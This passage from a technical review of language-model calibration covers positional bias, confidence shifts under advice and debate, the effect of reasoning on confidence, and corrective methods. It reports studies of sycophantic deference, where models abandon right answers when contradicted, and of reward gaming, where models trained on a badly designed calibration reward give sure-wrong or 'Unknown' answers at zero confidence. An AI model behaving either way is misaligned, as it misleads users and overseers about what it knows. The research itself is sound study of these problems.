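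But overall ECE can be low because errors cancel out. Llama 30B had a strong positional preference on MMLU even though it is a base model, so conversation training isn't required for such a preference.

Training for conversation could worsen the overconfidence caused by an existing preference for one position. Suppose a base model has two equally supported options and gives the first a probability of 0.70. If later training doubles the difference between the two logits, that probability rises to 0.84. The model still chooses the first option and is still right half the time if the correct answer appears equally often in each position, so its overconfidence grows from 20 percentage points to 34.

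There is some evidence that training for conversation also makes models more dependent on surface wording. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on paraphrased questions. Rewording accounted for a larger share of the variation in the chat model's answers than in the base model's. Averaging over paraphrases did little to improve the base model's calibration, which was already good on individual phrasings. The comparison covers only one pair of models, so the result may not hold for others.

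## How objections and longer reasoning change confidence

A model's confidence in an answer can change after it has given the answer. Chatbots sometimes defend a wrong answer and then abandon a right one as soon as someone objects, so the same model can be overconfident and then underconfident within a few messages. The reasoning a model writes before it answers can also change its confidence, but studies disagree about whether longer reasoning reduces or increases overconfidence.

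### Advice for and against an answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, produced both overconfidence and underconfidence in one experiment. The main model they tested, Gemma 3 12B, answered 2,000 questions about the latitude of cities, such as whether Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. They measured confidence as the token probability of the letter of the chosen answer, after rescaling the logits to bring confidence as close to accuracy as possible, which left an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.09.

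A second prompt then gave Gemma advice from a fictional language model, along with that model's stated accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%. The adviser's answer agreed with Gemma's, contradicted it, or was left blank. The researchers also either kept Gemma's first answer in the conversation or replaced it with "xx", which removed a memory that a human participant would keep. Gemma then answered again, and they measured its new confidence in the option it had first chosen.

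Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When the adviser contradicted the first answer, these rates were 85.0% and 39.2%. With its first answer visible, Gemma changed its answer only when the adviser contradicted it.

To judge whether these changes were reasonable, Kumaran and colleagues compared them with those of an ideal reasoner who follows Bayes' rule. If the initial confidence is *p* and the adviser is right with probability *a*, the ideal confidence after a contradiction is

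$$P(\text{first answer right} \mid \text{contradicted}) = \frac{p\,(1-a)}{p\,(1-a) + (1-p)\,a}$$

Suppose a model is 80% confident and the adviser is right 70% of the time. Disagreement from the adviser should lower the model's confidence to 0.24/0.38, or about 63%, and agreement should raise it to about 90%. An adviser that is right 50% of the time is guessing between the two options, so its answer should not change the model's confidence.

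The table shows how far Gemma's final confidence in its first answer was above or below the ideal, in percentage points.

| Adviser's answer | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.1 | +21.0 |
| Agrees | +5.1 | +9.0 |
| Contradicts | −30.0 | +8.6 |

Confidence is compared here with the ideal confidence rather than with accuracy, because the researchers chose the advice without regard to whether it was correct. With no advice, the ideal is the initial confidence, which roughly matched accuracy. The 21 points of confidence that Gemma gained when an answer was visible are therefore also overconfidence in the usual sense.

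When the first answer was hidden, a contradiction lowered confidence by 2.58 times the ideal amount on average, while agreement raised it by 1.095 times the ideal. In the example, a drop that large would take confidence from 80% to about 37%, low enough to reverse the answer. When Gemma's initial confidence was below 77%, it switched more than half the time even if the adviser was only 50% accurate. Some of those switches were random, since Gemma also changed its answer without any advice when its first answer was hidden.

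Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may have made models too deferential. They doubt that sycophancy, the tendency to go along with other people's views, is the whole explanation, because it should also exaggerate the effect of agreement. Part of the difference between the effects of contradiction and agreement may come from the confidence scale, since confidence that starts high has little room to rise. If the model in the example counted each piece of advice twice, a contradiction would lower its confidence by 2.2 times the ideal amount, while agreement would raise it by only 1.5 times the ideal amount. Giving too much weight to all advice can therefore produce a lopsided effect, though perhaps a smaller one than Gemma showed. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma had no record of an answer for the adviser to contradict, so its underconfidence in that case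 was not a reaction to criticism.

Three further experiments examined why a visible answer raises confidence:

- Gemma was not just copying. In an easy task about even numbers, it changed a visible answer 74.5% of the time when the researchers had replaced it with a wrong one, and 8.8% of the time when it was Gemma's own.
- The effect does not depend on the answer being in the prompt while the facts are only in the model's memory. It was about as large when the prompt listed the latitudes of 400 invented cities.
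- The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to another model. Gemma then changed its mind in 33.2% of cases with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden.

The last result agrees with Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' finding that models are more confident in answers presented as their own. GPT-4o made the same two errors as Gemma. The reasoning model o1-preview also tended to keep a visible answer, but its token probabilities were not available. A small DeepSeek model did not follow the advice at all.

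### Why confidence rises in debates

Models grew more confident as they debated opponents in Prasad and Nguyen (2025), *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*. Ten models held 60 debates on policy questions, each with an opening, a rebuttal and a closing speech. After each speech, the models privately stated their chance of winning. The average rose from 72.9% after the opening to 77.7% after the rebuttal and 83.3% after the closing.

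One side wins each debate, so calibrated debaters would average 50% confidence. The models were overconfident by 23 points at the start and 33 at the end, whichever side won. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished at 75% or higher. Calibrated debaters could not average that much confidence, but in a single debate, two sides with different information can both have reason for optimism. Prasad and Nguyen therefore go too far when they call such an outcome mathematically impossible.

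When models debated copies of themselves, their average confidence rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When the prompt told them that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, it rose from 50.0% to 57.1%. A difference in ability cannot explain this rise, because the debaters were copies of the same model.

Several differences in design could explain why contradiction lowered confidence in Gemma but not in the debaters:

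- **What disagreement reveals.** An adviser who is usually right gives evidence by disagreeing. A debating opponent has to disagree, so only the quality of its arguments is evidence. Debaters had no reason to lower their confidence merely because someone opposed them, though they had no reason to raise it either.
- **The model's own text.** By the final estimate, a debater had its own three speeches in front of it but only two of its opponent's. Gemma became more confident just from seeing a one-letter answer of its own, so three speeches could plausibly have a larger effect. Visibility alone is not enough, because Gemma still gave up 39.2% of its visible answers when the adviser contradicted them.
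- **The task.** The researchers assigned each debater a side and told it to argue for that side, while Gemma was free to change its answer.
- **The measure.** The debaters stated their chance of winning, which depends on a judge. Gemma's confidence was a token probability for a factual answer.

Neither study varied these features one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown. The two results are still compatible if a model's own text raises its confidence and a verdict from a supposedly reliable source lowers it.

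### Token probability after reasoning

The text a model writes while reasoning can also support its answer. In *Multiple Choice Questions*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2025) gave seven models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, the questions in MMLU. They prompted each model once to give only the letter of the answer, and once to write at least three steps of reasoning first. In every model, reasoning raised the average token probability of the chosen letter. The probability rose for both right and wrong answers, but more for wrong ones.

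Reasoning also raised accuracy, so higher confidence in wrong answers does not by itself show worse calibration. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 60% confidence in each and gets 60 right. After reasoning, it is 80% confident in each answer and gets 80 right. It is perfectly calibrated both times, even though its confidence in the 20 answers that are still wrong rose by 20 points. Confidence in right answers may also have risen less because it was already closer to 100%.

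The results are more worrying on subjects such as history and moral disputes, where reasoning hardly changed accuracy or even lowered it, while confidence in wrong answers still rose considerably. Fu and colleagues suggest that a model predicts its answer from both the question and the reasoning, so a convincing case for one option makes that option's letter more probable.

This changes what the token probability measures. Once the reasoning has named option B, the next letter is almost certain to be B, whether or not B is right. The model's probability of giving an answer before it starts to reason is an average over all the reasoning it might write:

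$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) = \sum_r P(r \mid \text{question}) \; P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}, r)$$

where *r* is one possible piece of reasoning. Suppose a model's reasoning leads to B in 70% of attempts and to C in 30%, and the letter it names then has a probability of 99%. Anyone who reads the token probability at the end of one attempt gets 99%, although the model gives B only about 70% of the time. If B is right in 70% of such cases, agreement among repeated samples is well calibrated and the token probability is overconfident by 29 points.

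*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) found this contrast in a much larger test, using 685,000 long answers that instruction-tuned and reasoning models gave to science and mathematics questions. Of four measures, only agreement among samples was well calibrated. A separate test measured the probability of each answer letter after reasoning. Gpt-oss and Magistral put nearly all the probability on one option. In DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, the probability remained spread over several options, and calibration was as good as in the base models or better.

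Müller and colleagues observed that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 examine several options in their reasoning, while gpt-oss and Magistral settle on one early. The researchers suspect that differences in training explain this, but could not test it. In gpt-oss, stated confidence tracked correctness on hard questions better than in most other models, even though its token probabilities had collapsed. Collapsed token probabilities are therefore weak evidence about the confidence a reasoning model would state.

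### More reasoning by the same model

Measuring stated confidence avoids the problem that the reasoning has already fixed the answer letter. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, argue that longer reasoning still causes overconfidence, because the model commits to an answer early and the rest of its reasoning supports that answer. They gave 47 trick questions to Llama 3.1 8B with four instructions that called for increasing amounts of reasoning. The mean confidence in the table is their reported accuracy plus their reported signed gap.

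| Instruction | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Signed gap (points) | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 95.4% | 46.1% | +49.3 | 0.044 |
| Two or three sentences first | 98.1% | 73.2% | +24.9 | 0.104 |
| Step-by-step solution | 98.9% | 65.3% | +33.6 | 0.050 |
| Several approaches, with checking | 98.4% | 73.9% | +24.5 | 0.015 |

These results contradict the paper's title. From the shortest to the longest reasoning, confidence rose by 3 points and accuracy by 28, so overconfidence halved. The argument about early commitment also holds only if reasoning cannot correct a wrong first answer, but the rise in accuracy suggests that reasoning often did so.

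The reported values for expected calibration error (ECE) cannot be right, because ECE cannot be smaller than the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy. With a gap of 49.3 points, ECE must be at least 0.493, but the paper reports 0.044. The paper's claim that calibration first worsens and then improves depends on these values. Only 42% of all replies were usable, and Hiremath and Hiremath warn that models may have left out a number more often when they were unsure.

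Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, ran a better test of the same question by setting Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini to low, medium and high reasoning effort and asking them to state their confidence. On average, more effort improved accuracy and calibration, but the effect depended on the questions. On GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8% from low to high effort and ECE fell by 5.5%. On the short factual questions of SimpleQA, accuracy rose only slightly and ECE rose by much more.

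They also looked at the questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so ECE equals mean confidence, which rose by 7 points in o3-mini and 2 in Claude from low to high effort. As in the example with 100 questions, a calibrated model could also show such a rise if it got more questions right overall. That explanation doesn't apply to the SimpleQA result, which is therefore better evidence that reasoning can raise confidence without adding knowledge.

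More reasoning effort did not make models more overconfident when they estimated quantities. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models 400 questions about population statistics, such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. Each model gave an estimate and a range that should contain the true value with 95% probability. The models were severely overconfident, as their ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. Higher effort made the ranges somewhat wider but did not significantly change how often they contained the true value.

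GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat, which do not reason before answering, were about as overconfident as the reasoning models, so Hobor and colleagues conclude that reasoning does not cause the overconfidence. However, the models did not all answer the same questions at every level of reasoning effort. At low effort, DeepSeek's reasoning model reached its output limit and failed to give a usable answer to 88.8% of the questions.

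*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) tested whether Gemini 2.5 Flash could guess if scientists had given statements in international climate reports low, medium, high or very high confidence. With more reasoning, its guesses became too high on average. Researchers often cite this as evidence that long reasoning causes overconfidence, but the study did not measure how sure the model was of its guesses, and a model could guess "high" while being quite unsure of that guess. Accuracy was 41.7% without reasoning, peaked at 45.0%, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens of reasoning, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576.

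### Models trained to reason

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared models trained to reason with ordinary chat models, rather than giving one model more room to reason. Their paper, *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, tested six reasoning models against chat models built on the same four base models. Both kinds reasoned step by step and then chose one of ten confidence levels. The reasoning models did better on ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 comparisons, which is consistent with the closer match between stated confidence and true probability that Michael and colleagues found.

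Better calibration does not come only from higher accuracy. On NonambigQA, a set of factual questions, GLM-Z1 was right less often than its chat counterpart (57% against 64%) but had a lower expected calibration error (0.209 against 0.246).

Six of the 36 comparisons are in doubt because the published scores for Qwen3 with its reasoning mode on match those of another model, QwQ, to three decimal places in every column. This is almost certainly a copying error. Comparing Qwen3 with reasoning on and off should have been the cleanest test, since the model itself stays the same.

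The best evidence about the cause comes from an experiment on one model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to remove particular elements from the model's reasoning, then prompted the model again for its answer and confidence.

| Reasoning given to the model | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA ECE | NonambigQA accuracy | NonambigQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.7% | 0.042 | 49.1% | 0.195 |
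| Without phrases of doubt, such as "maybe" | 72.6% | 0.109 | 50.0% | 0.262 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 50.0% | 0.341 |
| No reasoning | 69.7% | 0.150 | 45.7% | 0.359 |

Removing alternatives and backtracking from the reasoning, so that only the text supporting the final answer remained, hardly changed accuracy but left the model about as badly calibrated as it was with no reasoning at all. Removing a separate passage in which the model assessed its own confidence had much less effect. Yoon and colleagues also forced models to continue by adding the word "Wait", but this did not reliably improve calibration, so the content of the reasoning evidently matters more than its length. Showing ordinary chat models three examples of reasoning that considered alternatives improved calibration. On TriviaQA, GLM-4's ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029.

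The studies may differ because reasoning that tests rival answers can reveal grounds for doubt, while reasoning that only builds a case for one answer tends to raise confidence whether or not the answer is right. The advantage of reasoning models disappeared in debate, which calls for one-sided argument. Prasad and Nguyen found no relation between overconfidence and whether a model was trained to reason, and the three models with the highest opening confidence against other models, at 78% to 79%, were all reasoning models.

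## Which corrections work, and what they show about the causes

A correction can test a proposed cause. If option order makes a model overconfident, cancelling the effect of order should remove the excess confidence. But a drop in overconfidence is limited evidence for that cause, because anything that lowers confidence or makes the questions easier would also reduce overconfidence. A stricter test is whether the correction also raises confidence where the model was underconfident.

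### One rule for every answer

The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues recommended for image classifiers. It divides all of a model's logits by one number, the temperature *T*, before the softmax turns them into probabilities. For a question with two options, a confidence of *c* becomes

$$c' = \frac{c^{1/T}}{c^{1/T} + (1-c)^{1/T}}$$

At a temperature of 2, 90% confidence becomes 75% and 60% confidence becomes 55%. Developers choose the temperature that fits best on a set of questions with known answers. The most probable option stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

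A temperature above 1 lowers confidence everywhere, including where it was already too low. In the earlier two-option example, a preference for the first slot produced one group of answers with confidence 0.78 and accuracy 0.60, and another with confidence 0.79 and accuracy 0.90. A temperature of about 1.2 lowers mean confidence to the mean accuracy of 0.75, but the first group is still overconfident by 14 points, and the second is now underconfident by 14 points, up from 11.

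A more flexible rule would not help. In the same example, an option with a support of 0.89 in the second slot also has a confidence of 0.78. Answers with the same confidence are therefore right 60% or 89% of the time, depending on the slot, and any rule based only on confidence would give them the same corrected value.

The hard-easy effect creates the same problem. Claude Sonnet 4 was overconfident by 26 points on LSAT questions and underconfident by 16 on SAT questions, so a temperature that corrected the first error would worsen the second.

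Temperature scaling works best when something has stretched all the logits by the same factor. If training for conversation doubled every difference between logits, a temperature of 2 would undo it exactly. A successful correction is consistent with uniform stretching but doesn't prove it, since other causes could raise confidence in a similar way. A failed correction can be more informative, because if different groups of questions need different temperatures, the error depends on something besides the level of confidence.

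### Averaging over option orders

Averaging over orders targets the positional preference itself. With the same preference of 0.7 for the first slot and 0.3 for the second, a better option with a support of 0.6 gets a probability of 0.78 when it is first and 0.39 when it is second. The plain average is 0.58, slightly below the option's support of 0.6.

Averaging the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), recovers the support exactly, because the preference adds a fixed amount in one order and subtracts the same amount in the other:

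$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\ln\frac{0.78}{0.22} + \ln\frac{0.39}{0.61}\right] \approx 0.405 = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4}$$

With more than two options, one averages the logarithm of each option's probability over all the rotations, then converts the averages back into probabilities that add up to 1.

The plain average falls further short as the preference gets stronger. With a preference of 0.95 to 0.05 and a support of 0.9, the two probabilities are 0.99 and 0.32, and their average of 0.66 is underconfident by 24 points. Khan and colleagues also found underconfidence after plain averaging in their smaller Qwen3 model, when rounding its weights to 4 bits had left it with a strong preference for slot A. With one order at a time, the model's mean confidence was 68% and its accuracy 35%, so it was overconfident by 33 points. After plain averaging over four orders, its confidence was 39% and its accuracy 48%,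 so it was underconfident by 9 points. Averaging log-probabilities instead gave about the same accuracy, but they reported calibration only for the plain average.

Averaging lowered confidence and also raised the AUROC, from 0.69 to 0.72 in the undamaged small model and from 0.56 to 0.66 in the 4-bit one. Lowering every confidence by the same rule would not have changed the ranking of the answers, so the rise in AUROC is fairly good evidence that order had distorted the original confidence. However, averaging several readings can also remove noise that has nothing to do with position.

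Even exact averaging only recovers the model's support for the content, which may be miscalibrated. If later training had doubled the log-odds behind a calibrated support of 0.6, the average would be 0.69, leaving the model overconfident by 9 points. A temperature of 2 would then bring it back to 0.6. The two methods correct different errors, so the success of one doesn't rule out the cause that the other addresses.

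Averaging can also make a model settle on a wrong answer. Ok and colleagues multiplied each option's probability in one order by its probability in the reverse order, then chose the option with the largest product. On questions with at least three options, accuracy rose by 2.8 points, but the share of questions on which a model chose the same wrong option under every rotation rose by 6.2 points. In about nine in ten of these new stable errors, the model settled on the wrong option it had already chosen most often.

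In tests by Khan and colleagues in November 2026, two undamaged models sometimes changed their answers when the options were reordered, and 34% of these changes in one model and 25% in the other were from one wrong option to another. Averaging across orders can stop such changes without producing a right answer. Ok and colleagues' result is therefore a reason not to use agreement as a measure of confidence after averaging.

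A single reversal also leaves part of the preference in place. With four options, it swaps A with D and B with C, so it cancels a preference that changes steadily from A to D but not a preference for the outer letters over the inner ones. In the models that Ok and colleagues studied, the remaining part had on average about half the spread of the whole preference. Using all four rotations cancels any fixed preference, but requires asking each question four times.

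### Estimating the preference from a few questions

Zheng and colleagues devised a cheaper method, PriDe. For 1,000 questions with four options, asking every question in all four rotations takes 4,000 requests. PriDe can rotate just 50 of them, estimate the model's preference for each label, and use the average estimate to correct the other 950, which the model answers once each. That takes 1,150 requests and no knowledge of the right answers. The correction divides each label's probability by the preference *π* for that label and rescales the results:

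$$\text{support}_i \;\propto\; \frac{P(\text{label } i)}{\pi_i}$$

In the two-option example, dividing 0.78 by 0.7 and 0.22 by 0.3, then rescaling the results to sum to 1, lowers the first confidence from 0.78 to 0.60. Dividing 0.79 by 0.3 and 0.21 by 0.7, then rescaling in the same way, raises the second from 0.79 to 0.90. Temperature scaling cannot lower one confidence and raise the other when the two start out almost equal.

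Across 20 models, PriDe made accuracy more even over the labels and usually raised it a little. It mostly changed answers in which the model had low confidence, typically to the model's second choice, which fits the idea that the preference matters most in close decisions. Asking the model to be fair was less effective. When Zheng and colleagues told GPT-3.5 Turbo that the options were in random order and asked it to consider them without bias, the spread of its accuracy over the labels on MMLU rose from 5.5 points to 6.1. They did not measure calibration, so PriDe's benefit for confidence is a prediction from the formula.

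Ok and colleagues' tests of PriDe show a limit of that formula. If a model had the same letter preferences on every question, dividing them out should stop its answers from changing when the options are reordered. PriDe did spread the changing answers more evenly across the letters. Dividing by the same preferences assigned to the wrong letters, as a control, made the spread less even, so the estimated preferences are at least partly real. But the share of questions whose answer changed with the order stayed almost the same. Fixed preferences therefore explain which letters the changing answers land on much better than they explain why the answers change. The remaining changes may come from preferences that differ between questions or from errors in the estimate, and the experiment could not distinguish between the two.

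### Showing alternatives

People become less overconfident when they consider reasons why they might be wrong. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) tested a version of this on nine models. Each model answered factual questions without answer choices and gave its confidence, then answered them again from a list containing the right answer and three plausible wrong ones written by GPT-4o-mini. The table gives some of the results.

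| Model and questions | Accuracy, free answer | Accuracy, from a list | ECE, free answer | ECE, from a list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA (hard) | 35.1% | 73.4% | 0.450 | 0.037 |
| Llama 4 Scout, SimpleQA | 6.7% | 50.3% | 0.631 | 0.285 |
| GPT-4o, FaVIQ (medium) | 56.2% | 81.4% | 0.315 | 0.036 |
| GPT-4o, TriviaQA (easy) | 89.7% | 95.6% | 0.071 | 0.083 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, TriviaQA | 90.4% | 95.4% | 0.025 | 0.048 |

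The largest reduction in ECE was 90%, for GPT-4o on SimpleQA. But choosing from a list that always contains the right answer is easier than answering without one. GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 38 points and its ECE fell by 41. If it was overconfident at every level, its mean confidence fell only from about 80% to 77%, so nearly all the improvement came from accuracy. By the same calculation, Llama 4 Scout's mean confidence rose from about 70% to 79%. These results give little support to the idea that seeing alternatives made the models doubt their answers.

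On the easy questions, the list made GPT-4o's calibration slightly worse, with an ECE of 0.083. Only 4.4% of its answers were wrong, so overconfidence can account for at most about 0.044 of that error, and the rest must be underconfidence. Chhikara's suggestion that the list inflated the model's confidence is therefore at most a partial explanation.

The method is also limited in practice because someone who doesn't know the answer can't guarantee that it is on the list, and Chhikara did not test lists without it. Yoon and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that alternatives improve calibration, because removing them from a model's own reasoning made calibration worse but hardly changed accuracy.

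### Presenting the answer as the user's

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models are less confident in answers presented as the user's, so presenting answers this way may reduce overconfidence. The finding supports the claim that apparent authorship affects confidence, but not that it is the main cause of overconfidence, since the models were still overconfident about those answers.

The remedy could also create underconfidence. Suppose a model answers 95% of easy questions correctly and is 95% confident in its answers. If presenting those answers as the user's lowers its confidence by 16 points, about the average effect on P(True) in their main test, the model will be only 79% confident in answers that are right 95% of the time.

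Removing a model's bias towards its own answer can leave it underconfident when that answer is contradicted. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment on city latitudes, hiding Gemma's first answer removed a 21-point rise in confidence. But when an adviser contradicted the hidden answer, Gemma's confidence fell 30 points below the ideal.

### Correcting many groups at once

Multicalibration extends group-wise calibration to many overlapping groups at once. A program looks for groups of cases in which confidence is too high or too low on average, adjusts the confidence in those groups, and repeats until no large error remains. In the two-option example, it could use cases with known answers to lower 0.78 to 0.60 for answers from the first slot and raise 0.79 to 0.90 for answers from the second.

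*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) applies this to a model, Muse-Glimmer-30B, that judges which of two answers people would prefer. The correcting program received the model's stated confidence that the first answer was better and a numerical summary of how the two texts differed. It was trained on comparisons for which human preferences were known, with no biases specified in advance.

The study then checked groups defined by position, by length, and by whether an answer came from the judge's own model family. For each group, it added up the errors in order of confidence and measured the range of the running total. Compared with the uncorrected judge, the correction reduced this range by a median of 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. The best reductions from four simpler remedies, which included averaging the judge's confidence over both answer orders, were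 36%, 22% and 31% respectively. Specifying the groups to the program reduced the errors further, on average by about a third for length.

The program also did better than methods that apply one rule to all confidences, in all 14 combinations of dataset and bias. This is direct evidence that the judge's errors depended on more than its level of confidence. The program moved some confidences across 50%, which changed the verdict, and accuracy rose by 4.6 points on average, so it did more than make the judge more cautious.

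However, multicalibration is a poor test of causes, because it corrects any error it can predict, whatever the cause. If a judge is overconfident about long answers, the length itself may cause the overconfidence, or long answers may be common on topics that it judges badly. The same correction would work in both cases, and the study notes that its results don't show whether an attribute influences the judge. Reversing the order of two answers is a better test, because nothing else changes. Multicalibration also needs many cases with known outcomes. It did best on the largest datasets, and its guarantees are weaker for rare groups.

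### Rewarding calibrated confidence

The corrections so far leave the model itself unchanged. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed its training. Ordinary reward training for reasoning pays only for right answers. They subtracted the squared error of the stated confidence *q*, as in the Brier score:

$$R = \text{correct} - (q - \text{correct})^2$$

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward works out as

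$$E[R] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The second term is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so the model scores highest on average when it states its true chance of being right. With *p* = 0.6, it scores 0.36 on average if it states 60% and 0.20 if it claims certainty. The first term grows with *p*, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

The reward needs both parts. With only the Brier term, a model could earn the maximum by giving an answer sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, showed that this happens in practice. They trained Qwen2.5 3B with different rewards on questions with some of the supporting text removed. The table gives the model's accuracy under each reward.

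| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus the squared error | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Squared error only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

When the squared error counts double, a model that states its true chance of being right, *p*, as its confidence expects a reward of *p*(2*p* − 1). This is negative when *p* is below 50%, so the model then does better by giving up. Accuracy fell proportionally most on the hard questions, as this predicts, and some models trained with rewards of this kind answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence.

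Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the paragraphs. They then tested it on six other question sets, including SimpleQA, GPQA and school mathematics.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, unfamiliar sets | ECE, unfamiliar sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
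| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained with the correctness reward had an ECE equal to its error rate in both settings, which suggests it was nearly certain of every answer. Its AUROC was 0.50, so its confidence did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. With the calibration reward, AUROC was 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.68 on the unfamiliar sets, so that reward did more than lower confidence uniformly. But an ECE of 0.21 is still high, and on unfamiliar questions the model often gave contradictory answers confidences that added up to more than 100%.

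The new training also prompted the model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence. That alone could have caused the improvement, so Damani and colleagues tested the analysis and the reward separately. Adding the analysis to the model trained with the correctness reward lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, and removing it from the model trained with the calibration reward raised ECE from 0.03 to 0.09. The calibration reward therefore improved calibration much more than the analysis did.

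#### Why the gains shrink on unfamiliar tasks

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, propose a reason. During reward training, a model learns only from the confidences it actually writes. Before training, the three models they examined stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses. The strength of the push on a confidence value *i* is

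$$\text{push}_i = \pi_i \,(u_i - \bar{u})$$

where *π_i* is the probability that the model writes that value, *u_i* is the expected reward for it and *ū* is the average reward. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model almost always writes 0.95. Writing 0.30 would earn 0.42 more. But if the model writes 0.30 only once in 1,000 attempts, the push towards it is just 0.0004.

Qwen3-8B's stated confidence still clustered at a few high values after training with Damani and colleagues' reward. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder mathematics test than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. The training had lowered confidence overall without making it respond properly to difficulty, and much of the mechanism behind the hard-easy effect therefore remained.

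Wang and colleagues therefore added a supervised training stage beforehand. The model answered each question 50 times, and the target confidence for each response was halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). With a success rate of 30%, the target is 0.65 for a right response and 0.15 for a wrong one, and the average across responses is still 0.30. They used equal numbers of responses for every target value so that the model was trained to give low confidences as well as high ones. They trained it on the reasoning from right responses only.

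They then applied five kinds of calibration reward, with and without this preparation, and tested the models on eight sets of unfamiliar questions. The preparation lowered the average ECE from between 0.24 and 0.48 to between 0.17 and 0.19 across the five rewards, and accuracy rose slightly. The method from *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), which trains confidence separately from the answers, had an ECE of 0.32 without the preparation and 0.17 with it.

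The preparation alone lowered ECE on the unfamiliar sets from 0.47 to 0.25, but it also lowered AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61. This part of the ECE improvement looks like a general lowering of confidence, which would hurt an underconfident model. When the calibration reward followed the preparation, all five methods had a higher AUROC than they did without the preparation.

#### What the choice of reward shows about causes

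A calibration reward can correct overconfidence whatever caused it. Its success therefore shows that a model can learn to state more accurate confidences, but not that the lack of such a reward caused the original error.

Tan and colleagues provide more direct evidence about training, because they varied the reward while keeping the starting model and the questions the same. They designed several rewards that are all highest for honest confidence but differ in how much they penalise slight overconfidence and slight underconfidence. A model that learned perfectly would be calibrated under all of them. In practice, rewards that penalised overconfidence less tended to produce more confident models, and the correctness-only reward produced the most overconfident ones. The pattern held across three small models, except for Qwen3 4B on one set of mathematics questions, where many replies had an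 invalid format. The choice of reward in training can therefore raise or lower a model's confidence.

### Altered versions of memorised questions

None of these studies reports testing a correction on altered versions of questions that a model had memorised. Unfamiliar datasets may not include familiar questions with a changed detail, so testing on them is not a substitute. The modified HotpotQA questions come closer, but removing a paragraph takes away evidence without changing the right answer, so a memorised answer would still be correct.

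Several of the corrections would probably fail such a test. In the earlier invented example, a model was 95% confident in its answers to both original and altered questions, but was right on 97% of the originals and 10% of the altered ones. If half the questions are altered, a single rule that lowers every confidence to 53.5% would remove the overall gap between confidence and accuracy, but the model would be underconfident by 43.5 points on the originals and overconfident by 43.5 points on the altered questions. Averaging over option orders would change nothing if the model recognised the old answer in any position.

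Multicalibration could help only if its numerical summary of the text distinguished an altered question from the original, which may be difficult when they differ by one word. A calibration reward could train a model to account for such changes, but only if the training included altered questions and the model could detect the alterations. Training only on unaltered questions would reward high confidence in the familiar answer, because that answer is usually right for those questions.
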